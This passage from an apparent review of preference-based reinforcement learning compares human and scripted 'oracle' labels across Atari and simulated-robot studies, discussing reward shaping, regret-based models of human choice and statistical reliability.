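With three oracle runs, as in Atari, the difference between the human run and the oracle average has a standard deviation of about $1.15s$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two will differ by more than $s$ in about 39 percent of such comparisons. Extra oracle runs would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the single human run.

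Many scores do not follow a normal distribution, which makes a single run even harder to interpret. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated robot tasks. In a task that required swinging a pendulum upright, 30 percent of the runs with PPO, a widely used algorithm, failed. They also found significant variation in some Atari games with DQN, the deep Q-learning method on which the 2018 agents were based. If each run in the human and oracle experiments had the same 30 percent risk of failure, all three oracle runs would fail together less than 3 percent of the time. Bad luck in a single human run could then look like a total failure of the labels.

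Small numbers of runs can mislead even when researchers combine many games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compares five algorithms on 26 Atari games, with 100 runs of each. The researchers found that one algorithm may be better than another with a higher published score, and that reliable comparisons of median scores needed about 50 to 100 runs. But their agents trained for only 100,000 steps, and results vary especially widely when training is this short.

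The finding that people did about as well as the oracle or slightly worse is more reliable than the result for any one game, because it draws on many tasks in two studies. But the score differences alone are not strong evidence that people label worse. In the 2018 study, human and oracle labels led to clearly different scores in four games, and human labels did worse in three of them. If either kind of label were equally likely to do worse in each game, human labels would do worse in at least three of the four about 31 percent of the time.

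The case against the human labels is stronger in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong than in Q\*bert, because in those three games the reward models themselves failed to match the score. For the 2017 failure in Q\*bert, we have only a single run and the researchers' suggestion that the clips were confusing. A few more runs with human labels, each requiring about five hours of labeling, would have shown whether the agent usually failed at the first level.

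## When human labels did better: reward shaping

Human labels led to higher scores than oracle labels on the four-legged robot Ant and the racing game Enduro in 2017, and on the shooting game BeamRider in 2018. The human labels may have produced a reward that was easier to learn from, which may also be why agents trained with 1,400 oracle labels slightly outperformed agents trained on the true reward. When points are rare, an agent may take millions of steps to learn what earns them. A person who prefers clips of the agent heading the right way gives it something to learn from much earlier.

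This is reward shaping, and it doesn't always help. In three other games, people's ideas of good play lowered the score.

### Bonuses that leave the goal unchanged

A bonus for intermediate steps can change which behavior is optimal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress toward a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again on every lap.

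A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of bonus never causes this problem. It is the potential shaping that the EPIC distance removes before it compares two reward functions. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually higher for more promising states. For moving from $s$ to $s'$, the agent then receives the bonus

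$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the true reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over $T$ steps of play, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As play continues, $\gamma^T$ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent's actions cannot change. Any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

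Suppose an agent stands on square A, with square B next to it and a prize just beyond B. The prize is worth 3 points and ends the game. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the prize is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$. To help the agent, a designer adds 1 point for every step toward the prize and nothing for steps back. The direct walk is now worth $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. But pacing between A and B forever earns a point on every other step, for a total of $1/(1 - 0.81) \approx 5.3$, so the best policy is now to pace and never take the prize.

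If the potential is 1 at B and 0 at both A and the end of the game, stepping from A to B earns 0.9 and stepping back loses 1. The discounted total for the round trip is $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$, so pacing earns nothing. The last step earns $3 - 1 = 2$, so the direct walk is worth $0.9 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.7$, the same as before. The agent still gets an immediate reward for its first step in the right direction.

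Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for agents that learn by estimating the value of each action, such a bonus has the same effect as adding the potential to their initial estimates. The agent makes the same updates throughout training either way. The bonus therefore works like prior knowledge of which states are promising, which the agent can correct from experience if it is wrong.

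### Why a labeler's habits need not fit the formula

A labeler only chooses between clips and never writes down a bonus. To agree with the formula of Ng and colleagues, the choices would have to follow a particular rule. Leaving out the discount, which hardly matters over 1.7 seconds, the labeler would have to rank each clip by

$$R(\sigma) + \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is again the true reward earned in the clip. In words, the labeler would add to the points how much more promising the situation is at the end of the clip than at the start.

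People can easily depart from this formula. They may favor a clip because the agent is in a good position throughout, even though the formula gives credit only for reaching that position. They may also overlook a retreat after rewarding the agent's approach. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues even discouraged the comparison that the formula requires by telling their contractors not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation.

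The reward model can add to the problem. In Atari, its input was four observations at a time, or about a quarter of a second of play. That is enough to show which way a character is moving, but not whether it has just walked away from the same spot.

### Ant and the instruction to stand upright

The contractors who labeled Ant had to judge first whether the robot was standing upright and, failing that, how high its center was. They used speed to the right only to break ties. Christiano and colleagues think the emphasis on standing upright was useful reward shaping and explains why human labels worked significantly better than oracle labels on this task. The true reward contained a similar bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

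The oracle adds posture and speed together. A robot that slides forward quickly on its back can therefore score higher than one that stands still, if its speed earns more than the posture bonus. A contractor who followed the instructions would always choose the standing robot. Early in training, when the robot often fell over, posture would have decided many of the human labels, and speed would have decided more of them once the robot could stand. The agent may have learned to stand before it learned to run. Nobody has checked this against the labels.

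Because the researchers wrote the instruction, the result is weak evidence about whether untrained people are good at shaping rewards. A program could have applied the same rule, with uprightness first and speed second. Testing such an oracle would have separated the effect of the rule from the effect of having a person apply it, but the 2017 paper reports no such test.

The instruction also doesn't fit the potential formula. It ranks a clip in which the robot stands throughout above one in which it gets up from the ground, although the robot that gets up has improved its situation more. An agent could do quite well by this standard by standing still, but in this task the tiebreak on speed gave it enough reason to move.

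### Enduro and the choice of learning algorithm

For Enduro, the guide told contractors that the agent should pass as many cars as possible and avoid being passed. An agent that explores at random rarely passes a car, so it learns little from the true reward or from oracle labels. According to Christiano and colleagues, people tended to reward any progress toward passing a car, and the agent trained on their labels outscored even the agent that received the true reward at every step.

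(The continuous scoring that Ibarz and colleagues describe would give even a poor driver some reward, which is hard to square with this account.)

The 2017 Atari agents learned with an algorithm called A3C. In the 2018 paper's comparison of agents trained without recordings, the A3C agents scored about 0 in Enduro with either 3,300 or 5,500 labels, while the newer DQN agents scored at least 1,400.

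The comparison doesn't name the labeler behind the A3C scores, but three details show that it was almost certainly the oracle:

- The 2017 human runs in Atari used 5,500 labels, so the scores for 3,300 labels can't come from people.
- A score of 0 in Enduro doesn't fit a game in which human labels beat the true reward.
- The comparison gives 13,000 points in Q\*bert for 5,500 labels, while the agent with human labels never got past the first level.

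The DQN scores come from oracle labels too, because Ibarz and colleagues used human labels only together with recordings.

Oracle labels therefore contained enough information to teach an agent Enduro, but A3C failed to use it. Much of the advantage of human labels in 2017 came from making up for that weakness. Christiano and colleagues hint at this when they remark that their result with human labels was comparable to DQN's.

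The 2018 study also trained a deep Q-learning (DQN) agent on human labels in this game, and it scored about as well as with oracle labels. But that agent had recordings of a rather poor driver to imitate, so the setup differed from the 2017 one in more than the algorithm. Human labels might still have given DQN a small advantage without the recordings, but nobody tested this.

### BeamRider

BeamRider is the weakest of the three cases. Ibarz and colleagues say in a parenthesis that human labels did better "probably because of implicit reward shaping by the human". They don't say what the labelers rewarded or why it helped. The 2017 guide for the game doesn't obviously explain it either, since it only calls shooting enemy ships good and getting shot very bad.

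Chance could also have produced the result. If human and oracle labels were equally good in all nine games and scores were normally distributed, a single human run would beat the average of three oracle runs by more than two standard deviations in at least one game about 32 percent of the time.

### When shaping lowered the score

Human labels did clearly worse than oracle labels in Montezuma's Revenge, the standard example of a game that is hard to explore. The player must climb through a series of dangerous rooms to reach keys and treasure. Ibarz and colleagues had reason to expect that people would help most in such games, because a person can see that an agent is on the right track long before it scores.

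Part of the reason was that people punished deaths, which the score ignores, and the agent became passive. Suppose a reward model learns to give 1 for a key and −1 for a death, and an inexperienced agent dies ten times for every key it reaches. Exploring then earns the agent a net learned reward of −9 per key, while standing still earns 0. The agent might eventually learn to reach the key safely if it kept exploring, but it has no incentive to do so.

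A penalty for each death also breaks the rule of Ng and colleagues. An agent that dies and restarts in the same place has gone around a loop. Under potential shaping, the discounted bonuses around that loop would add up to zero except for a small effect of the discount, but the death penalty produces a loss every time around.

In Pong and Breakout, where people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, the agents sometimes learned to drop the ball because the game then restarted with an easy shot. As with the pacing between squares A and B, repeating the loop of dropping the ball, restarting and hitting it increases the total learned reward whenever the reward for the easy hit is larger than the penalty for the drop.

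The preference for hits may have come partly from the instructions. The guide that Christiano and colleagues wrote for Breakout lists hitting the ball with the paddle first, before breaking blocks. Their guide for Pong mentions only getting the ball past one paddle or the other, so the preference in Pong seems to have come from the labelers. The 2018 paper doesn't include a guide, but if both studies used the same one, an instruction that differed from the score helped in Ant but hurt in Breakout.

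Ibarz and colleagues also found that people preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The labelers meant to encourage exploration, but their labels created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, unproductive behavior.

New labels usually correct an exploit once it shows up in the clips, but a reward pit can look fine in each clip. If the agent keeps walking toward a ladder and turning back, a clip of the approach shows what the labeler wants to encourage, and 1.7 seconds is too short to show the repetition. An oracle would have called any two clips without points a tie, which tends to bring the learned reward for the approach back down.

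### Feedback that depends on the learner

Ibarz and colleagues say the harmful effect was not new, and cite *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) for the view that people are bad at shaping rewards. That paper's argument is more specific. When an algorithm treats people's feedback as a reward to maximize, the feedback often creates positive reward cycles, which are loops whose total reward is positive. MacGlashan and colleagues blame how the algorithm uses the feedback more than the people who give it.

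In their experiment, online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behavior was scripted. In the first two rounds, the dog was bad (it walked through the green squares), alright (it took a detour around them) or good (it took the shortest permitted path). In the third round, every dog took the detour.

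All trainers therefore saw the same first step in the third round, but their feedback depended on how the dog had behaved before. Trainers whose dog had been bad gave the step 9.8 on average, while those whose dog had already been taking the detour gave −18.3 and those whose dog had been good gave −10.8. People praised the step when it improved on what they had come to expect from the dog.

MacGlashan and colleagues compare this kind of feedback to an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behavior:

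$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the learner's expected return from state $s$ under its current policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is its expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage of a good action shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, which matches the way trainers gradually praise a trained animal less. The researchers built an algorithm that uses feedback this way and taught a small wheeled robot five behaviors with it.

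Comparisons avoid part of the difficulty, because a trainer who has come to expect more will probably judge both clips in a pair more strictly, which need not change the preference between them. Still, the result raises the possibility that the 2017 contractors were not reporting reward at all when they picked a clip.

### Judging clips by regret

The Bradley–Terry formula in both early studies assumes that people choose by the reward earned within each clip, also called its partial return:

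$$P_{\text{return}}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))\big)}$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behavior in the clip falls short of the best available. Write $V^*(s)$ for the return that perfect play would earn from state $s$. In a task without chance events, the regret of a clip is

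$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

and the clip with less regret is more likely to win:

$$P_{\text{regret}}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))\big)}$$

Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips score −2, so the 2017 oracle would record a tie. The first clip has a regret of 0, because nothing better was possible. The second has a regret of 4, for the two wasted steps and the two needed to undo them. If people choose by regret, they will prefer the first clip about 98 percent of the time.

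The negative of regret equals $R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$. A labeler would have to judge clips by this quantity to agree with potential shaping that uses $V^*$ as the potential. A person who judged clips by regret would therefore shape the reward without changing the goal, at least in tasks without chance events.

Where chance plays a part, Knox and colleagues measure regret by the quality of each decision and leave out luck:

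$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

The stars mean that perfect play follows each action, so $A^*$ compares an action with the best one available. MacGlashan and colleagues had instead compared an action with the learner's current policy.

The difference affects what an agent can learn from labels. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins $w$ points or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is better than the safe action if $w$ is 11 and worse if $w$ is 9. In both cases, a labeler that always prefers the clip with more reward, as the 2017 oracle did, ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, so the agent can't learn whether to gamble from any number of these labels. A labeler that judges by regret prefers both outcomes of the gamble to the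 safe action when $w$ is 11, and the safe action to both outcomes when $w$ is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret labels always determine the best policies, while perfect labels based on partial return sometimes don't.

### What people chose in a delivery game

To find out which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues had online workers judge clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each ordinary move subtracted 1 or 2 points, depending on the road surface, while a coin added a point and a roadblock subtracted one. The workers first learned these rules, stated as amounts of money, and practiced driving the van. After removing workers who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

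They measured how well each formula predicted the choices, using the same cross-entropy loss that trains a reward model:

| Assumption about people's choices | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Every choice is a coin flip | 0.69 |
| People choose by partial return | 0.62 |
| People choose by regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the choices better, but neither formula did very well. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to assigning a probability of about 57 percent to the option people chose, compared with 54 percent for a loss of 0.62. Ties lower both figures, since these formulas can do no better than 50 percent on a tie.

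In a second, more direct test, the researchers took pairs of clips with the same difference in earned reward and checked whether people still favored the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. They did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. People were evidently using information about where the van started and ended, which partial return ignores.

The researchers also trained reward models on the human labels. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, the models that assumed regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those that assumed partial return. With 180 or more, both kinds always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers included part of the data only to help the partial-return models, which did worse than random driving without it.

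These workers differed from the Atari contractors in ways that favor regret. They knew exactly what every event was worth, and the map was small enough for them to see where the van should go. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes people can recognize the best behavior, which becomes less true as people know less about the task. They also suspect that training and the design of the labeling page can push people toward judging either outcomes or decisions. The 2017 contractors had only five minutes of practice at each Atari game, and their instructions encouraged them to judge outcomes.

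### Using an advantage as a reward

If people do judge by regret, both early studies fitted the wrong formula to their labels, yet the method worked. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The two formulas are the same except that one sums reward over the clip and the other sums $A^*$. A reward model fitted to regret labels therefore learns an approximation of $A^*$, which the agent maximizes as if it were a reward.

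Using an exact $A^*$ as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because the best action in every state has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one. The agent also learns these policies sooner, since the penalty for a wrong step arrives immediately. Under the true reward, it may have to work out that a step matters because of a prize fifty steps later. Ng and colleagues had already identified $V^*$ as an especially good potential, and shaping the true reward with it produces exactly this advantage.

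Knox and colleagues tested this in 100 small simulated tasks. They fitted a model to 100,000 error-free regret labels and then trained agents with Q-learning, a simpler relative of the 2018 algorithm. The agents learned faster from the fitted model than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantage.

An approximate advantage can mislead an agent that uses it as a reward, because errors may leave the best action in some states with a value above or below zero. If the values around a loop add up to more than zero, an agent without discounting can repeat the loop forever and never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task even when it should continue. In 1,080 runs on grid worlds, the researchers compared agents that maximized the approximate advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest value in each state.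 The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

Both early studies avoided part of this problem by hiding the ends of episodes, since an agent that experiences one continuous game can't choose to finish early. Knox and colleagues suggest that the trouble with endings may be one reason fixed-length tasks became common. But hiding the endings doesn't remove loops that yield more reward than playing as intended, and the reward pits of 2018 look like such loops.

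### Whether regret explains the early wins

Knox and colleagues write only that their analysis "perhaps" explains the success of learning from human preferences in general. They don't analyze the 2017 labels or claim to explain Ant or Enduro.

Enduro best fits the theory that labelers judge clips by regret. A driver who closes in on another car has better prospects at the end of the clip than at the start, so a labeler who judges by regret would reward the approach before the driver has passed anyone. But a labeler who simply likes cars that get close to other cars would give many of the same labels. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to compare a clip of a car that stays close to the next one with a clip of a car catching up from far behind. If both clips earn the same points, a labeler who judges by regret would prefer the car that is catching up. Nobody has published such a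 test on the Enduro labels.

The regret theory isn't needed to explain the Ant labels, because the labelers' instructions already explain them. The instructions rank a robot that stands throughout above one that gets up, and ranking by regret would often reverse that order.

The games where human labels did worse are evidence against regret as a general account of how these labelers judged. People who judged by regret would have punished deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, since a player who dies loses time and position. They would also have punished standing still, because a good player would have used the time to move toward a key. In Pong, they would not have rewarded missing the ball and then making an easy hit. The labelers may have tried to judge by regret without knowing the games well enough, or the reward model may have learned their judgments badly, but then the theory no longer predicts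 in which games human labels should do better.

The regret theory is therefore compatible with the 2017 results in which human labels beat oracle labels, but it doesn't explain them. Human labels did better on only two of the fifteen tasks. One of those wins came from an instruction that a program could have followed, and the other depended largely on the algorithm's difficulty with the game.

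## Later tests of whether oracle labels can stand in for people

### The oracle becomes the usual labeler

After 2018, most researchers who developed new ways of learning from preferences tested them on oracle labels, which come from a program that many of them call a scripted teacher. *B-Pref* gives the main reason for using these labels, which is that researchers can't evaluate new methods quickly if people have to answer. Metz and colleagues compared six types of feedback in ten environments and simulated all six so that they could work at a larger scale and make their results reproducible.

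Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method that trains the reward model to give low rewards to random behavior before any clips are labeled. They ran four existing algorithms with and without the method on nine simulated robot tasks, with five runs per condition, for a total of 360 runs. The method helped significantly in 23 of the 36 comparisons and never did significant harm. An oracle provided the labels for all of these runs, but they also ran a separate study with 16 people.

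Muslimani and Taylor also reviewed how other researchers had tested their methods. They found that fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than the researchers themselves, as reported in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026). Researchers are poor substitutes for ordinary labelers because they know what kind of answer helps their own method.

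The word "oracle" has since taken on a broader meaning. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use it in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* for an accurate but expensive labeler, which may be a person or a large vision–language model. They report that their method needs 50 to 80 percent fewer oracle answers. This figure measures a saving in human time only if people would have given answers of the same quality.

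### Fifty people for every pair

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared the oracle's labels with those from a large crowd. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run, using human labels, oracle labels or the true reward. The oracle followed the 2017 rule, and they used the same version of PEBBLE with both kinds of labels.

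Each agent trained for 500,000 steps and explored without a reward for the first 10,000. Ten rounds of labeling followed, 20,000 steps apart, with 100 pairs labeled in each. The last round came at step 190,000, and for the remaining 62 percent of training the agent maximized the reward predicted by a frozen model.

Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. The instructions for walking came from Christiano and colleagues, and the researchers wrote similar ones for standing and running. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers. The crowd saw 200 pairs per round, twice as many as the reward model needed, because the researchers discarded pairs that most people could not judge, though never more than 27 in a round. The researchers trained ten agents per condition, and each human-label run drew its own random 100 pairs from the crowd's answers.

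Taking the majority answer of fifty people removes most careless mistakes. If each person picks the better clip 60 percent of the time, the majority is right in about 90 percent of pairs. When the crowd's label contradicts the oracle's, the cause is therefore more likely to be a shared misperception or a different idea of the task than carelessness. The labels are also much more expensive than usual, so the results may overstate the quality of the human labels that a normal project could afford.

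### Nearly equal until the labeling stops

The table gives normalized returns, where 1 again means doing as well as with the true reward. The researchers calculated them step by step and averaged them over a stretch of training.

| Task | Human labels, up to step 190,000 | Oracle labels, up to step 190,000 | Human labels, after step 190,000 | Oracle labels, after step 190,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
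| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

While labeling continued, human and oracle labels led to almost the same returns. After labeling stopped, the agents trained with oracle labels earned higher returns on every task, with the largest gap on the standing task.

Metcalf and colleagues think that people become less able than the oracle to guide the agent once its behavior is close to the goal, so the reward model learns too little about skilled behavior. The results for walking fit this explanation, since the crowd and the oracle agreed less often in the last two rounds. But agreement rose slightly toward the end in standing and running, and standing had by far the largest gap. Standing also had the lowest agreement over all of training, so if the labels caused that gap, the problem probably began well before the last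 rounds.

People also came to agree more with one another. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $\bar P$ is the share of pairs of people who gave the same answer and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The paper is inconsistent about what this means: it describes late labeling as a harder task for people in one place and as an easier one in another.

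If people agree more and their labels still train worse agents, they may share a standard that differs from the reward formula. Pictures of the trained agents give some support for this. The robot that people taught to walk has both feet off the ground in one frame, so it is technically running. The researchers could not tell whether the robot taught to run ever leaves the ground, and they suggest the two behaviors may be swapped. A person watching short clips could easily accept either gait.

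The gap opened when the reward models froze, and agents trained on a frozen model can exploit errors that new labels would have corrected. Human and oracle labels stopped at the same step, so the reward models trained on human labels must have been worse in some way. But the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed and corrected the problem if they had kept labeling.

### Better human labels in the first round

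The first round allows a cleaner comparison. No agent had yet received any labels, so the crowd and the oracle judged exactly the same clips for all three tasks. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels and then an agent for 20,000 steps. This time human labels led to higher returns:

| Task | Human labels | Oracle labels | Share of pairs with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
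| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 58% |

These values compare agents early in training. An agent with the true reward takes longer to learn running than standing, so despite the 1.01 for running, both agents were probably still running badly.

The last column also understates agreement. The oracle never declared a tie in this round, so every pair that the crowd called a tie counts as a disagreement. If the crowd had called 30 percent of the pairs ties, agreement could not have exceeded 70 percent.

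### The explanation through ties

Metcalf and colleagues believe the human labels did better because of ties. In the first round, the robot's movements look mostly random, so people often see no meaningful difference between two clips. The oracle still picks a winner based on the small difference in reward.

The loss function shows why this could matter. If the reward model gives the first clip a probability $p$ of winning, fitting pushes the difference between the clips' totals up or down with a strength of

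$$\mu_1 - p$$

where $\mu_1$ is the first clip's share of the label, as before. An untrained model gives about 50 percent to each clip. A win then pushes the totals apart with a strength of 0.5, however trivial the difference in reward, while a tie, with $\mu_1 = 0.5$, doesn't push them at all.

The crowd declared ties and the oracle didn't, but the researchers never changed the ties alone, so we can't tell whether the ties raised the returns. They could have tested this by replacing each of the crowd's ties with the oracle's choice and training the agents again, or by letting the oracle declare a tie whenever two rewards were close. In *B-Pref*, a labeler that declared ties this way did help on a hard walking task, so it is plausible that ties helped here too.

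The researchers sometimes attribute the difference more broadly to people's weaker preferences. The fifty answers were divided for most pairs, but the reward model received only the majority answer, so a narrow majority and a unanimous vote produced the same label. A label could indicate a weak preference only when the majority chose a tie.

Their closest test of the idea compared three ways of choosing 100 pairs from the first round:

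| Choice of pairs | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreement between people | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Least agreement between people | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Leaving out the disputed pairs lowered the returns in standing and walking, which fits the explanation. But training mainly on disputed pairs gave the worst result in every task. The random choice may have done well because it included more varied behavior. The test also doesn't isolate ties, because a pair that everyone calls a tie counts as high agreement. Since only about 173 pairs were usable, the groups with the most and least agreement shared about 27 of them.

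Ties can also do harm. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) replaced the oracle with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that received each clip as a list of coordinates. They queried it twice about every pair, reversing the order of the clips the second time. When the two answers conflicted, recording a tie trained the reward model less well than discarding the pair. These ties came from inconsistent answers and not from clips of equal quality, so they don't refute Metcalf and colleagues, but a tie evidently helps only when the labeler has judged the clips to be equally good.

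The same work shows that the rate of agreement with the oracle is a poor guide to how well labels work for training. Before Tu and colleagues added the second question, the language model's labels matched the oracle's in 58.2 percent of pairs, and a robot arm trained on them to press a button performed poorly throughout. In the first round of running, the crowd's labels matched the oracle's just as rarely but worked slightly better than the oracle's. The rate doesn't distinguish a harmless tie between two bad clips from a mistake about which clip comes closer to the goal.

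### Human labels on fixed datasets

Metcalf and colleagues needed new human labels in every round because each agent kept producing new behavior. Other researchers avoid this by training agents on a fixed set of recordings, so people label the clips only once. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) describes a platform for collecting such labels, along with large, reusable crowd-sourced datasets. The paper says that it does not analyze human irrationality in depth.

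Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used human labels on recordings of simulated robots and found that results depended heavily on the design of the reward model. The standard model gives each moment a reward based only on the current state and action, and adds up these rewards with equal weight. Kim and colleagues thought that people remember what happened earlier in a clip and pay more attention to striking moments. Their model therefore predicts choices from a weighted sum,

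$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

in which the reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ on the whole clip. They averaged eight runs on each of twelve datasets:

| Tasks | True reward | Human labels, standard model | Human labels, weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 |
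| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 |

With the standard model alone, these human labels would have looked much worse than they were. Oracle labels are unlikely to reveal the standard model's weakness, because the oracle also adds up the rewards of single moments with equal weight. A test on oracle labels therefore favors reward models that make the same assumption.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared oracle labels with human labels. Its method starts with ten labeled pairs, uses a network trained on videos to find similar clips, and labels thousands more pairs by their resemblance to the first ten. The human labels for the hopping and walking robots came from Kim and colleagues. For the arm tasks, four people without a robotics background labeled the clips.

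The last column of this table comes from a separate test in the same paper, in which agents trained on the same recordings with a reward that was always zero:

| Dataset | Oracle labels | Human labels | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium and expert play | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker, play from partial training | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker, medium and expert play | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
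| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

(The paper says that it tested six datasets but lists seven. It also gives the last two tasks the same spread between runs for the oracle labels, which looks like a copying error, since its main results give them different spreads. Their averages of 57.6 match the main results, so the overall average is unaffected.)

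Luu and colleagues call the drop for the walking robot slight, but in the dataset with expert play it is more than 17 points. Without that dataset, the averages would be 73.7 for oracle labels and 72.9 for human labels. In the expert dataset, agents trained on human labels even scored below agents with no useful reward. An agent with a zero reward can do well there because half of the recordings show an expert, and its training keeps it close to the recorded behavior. An agent that scores lower probably has a reward that leads it away from the good examples.

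The small number of labels may be the cause. When ten labels determine the labels of thousands of other pairs, one unusual choice can affect much of the training data. On the same recordings, Kim and colleagues trained agents on a larger set of human labels. The agents scored 108.3 with the standard reward model and 110.1 with Kim and colleagues' own model, about the same as with the true reward.

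The comparison also leaves out an eighth dataset, which records a hopping robot during partial training. Including it might have reversed the small difference between the averages. Luu and colleagues used human labels for this dataset in all their main experiments because they found scripted labels ineffective even in large numbers. That claim is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which an agent with scripted labels for the additional pairs scored 91.3 on this dataset, more than the 87.5 of an agent with the true reward. The paper doesn't explain the conflict.

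### Whether the better method stays better

Researchers mostly use oracles to find out which of several methods works best. For that purpose, the same method has to score highest with both human and oracle labels, but the scores themselves don't have to match. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using oracles to develop methods and to test their parts. But they trained only one preference method, so their experiment can't show whether two methods would rank in the same order with human labels as with oracle labels.

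*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) uses both human and scripted labels to test a method that trains an agent on preferences without fitting a reward model. The researchers compared it with two learning algorithms that used the reward model of Kim and colleagues. The new method had the best average with both kinds of labels. One of the two algorithms did about as well with either kind, but the second did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, so the new method's lead over it depended on which labels were used. The researchers warn against treating the two kinds of labels as interchangeable.

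Kharyal and colleagues compared a new method with an older one on ratings, where the labeler judges one clip at a time on a scale. Their simulated labeler divides the range of true returns into bands and rates each clip by its band. With these ratings, the new method either learned significantly faster or reached a higher return than the older one on all three tasks they tried with fixed recordings. They then asked eight people to rate clips, seven of whom rated the arm task Reacher and six of whom rated Hopper.

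People rated clips quite differently from the program. They used between 4 and 12 rating levels and often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. The new method still performed clearly better on both tasks, with an average return of 1,410 against 724 in Hopper. On Reacher, where the researchers plotted the new method's results with both kinds of ratings, simulated ratings led to slightly better results than human ones.

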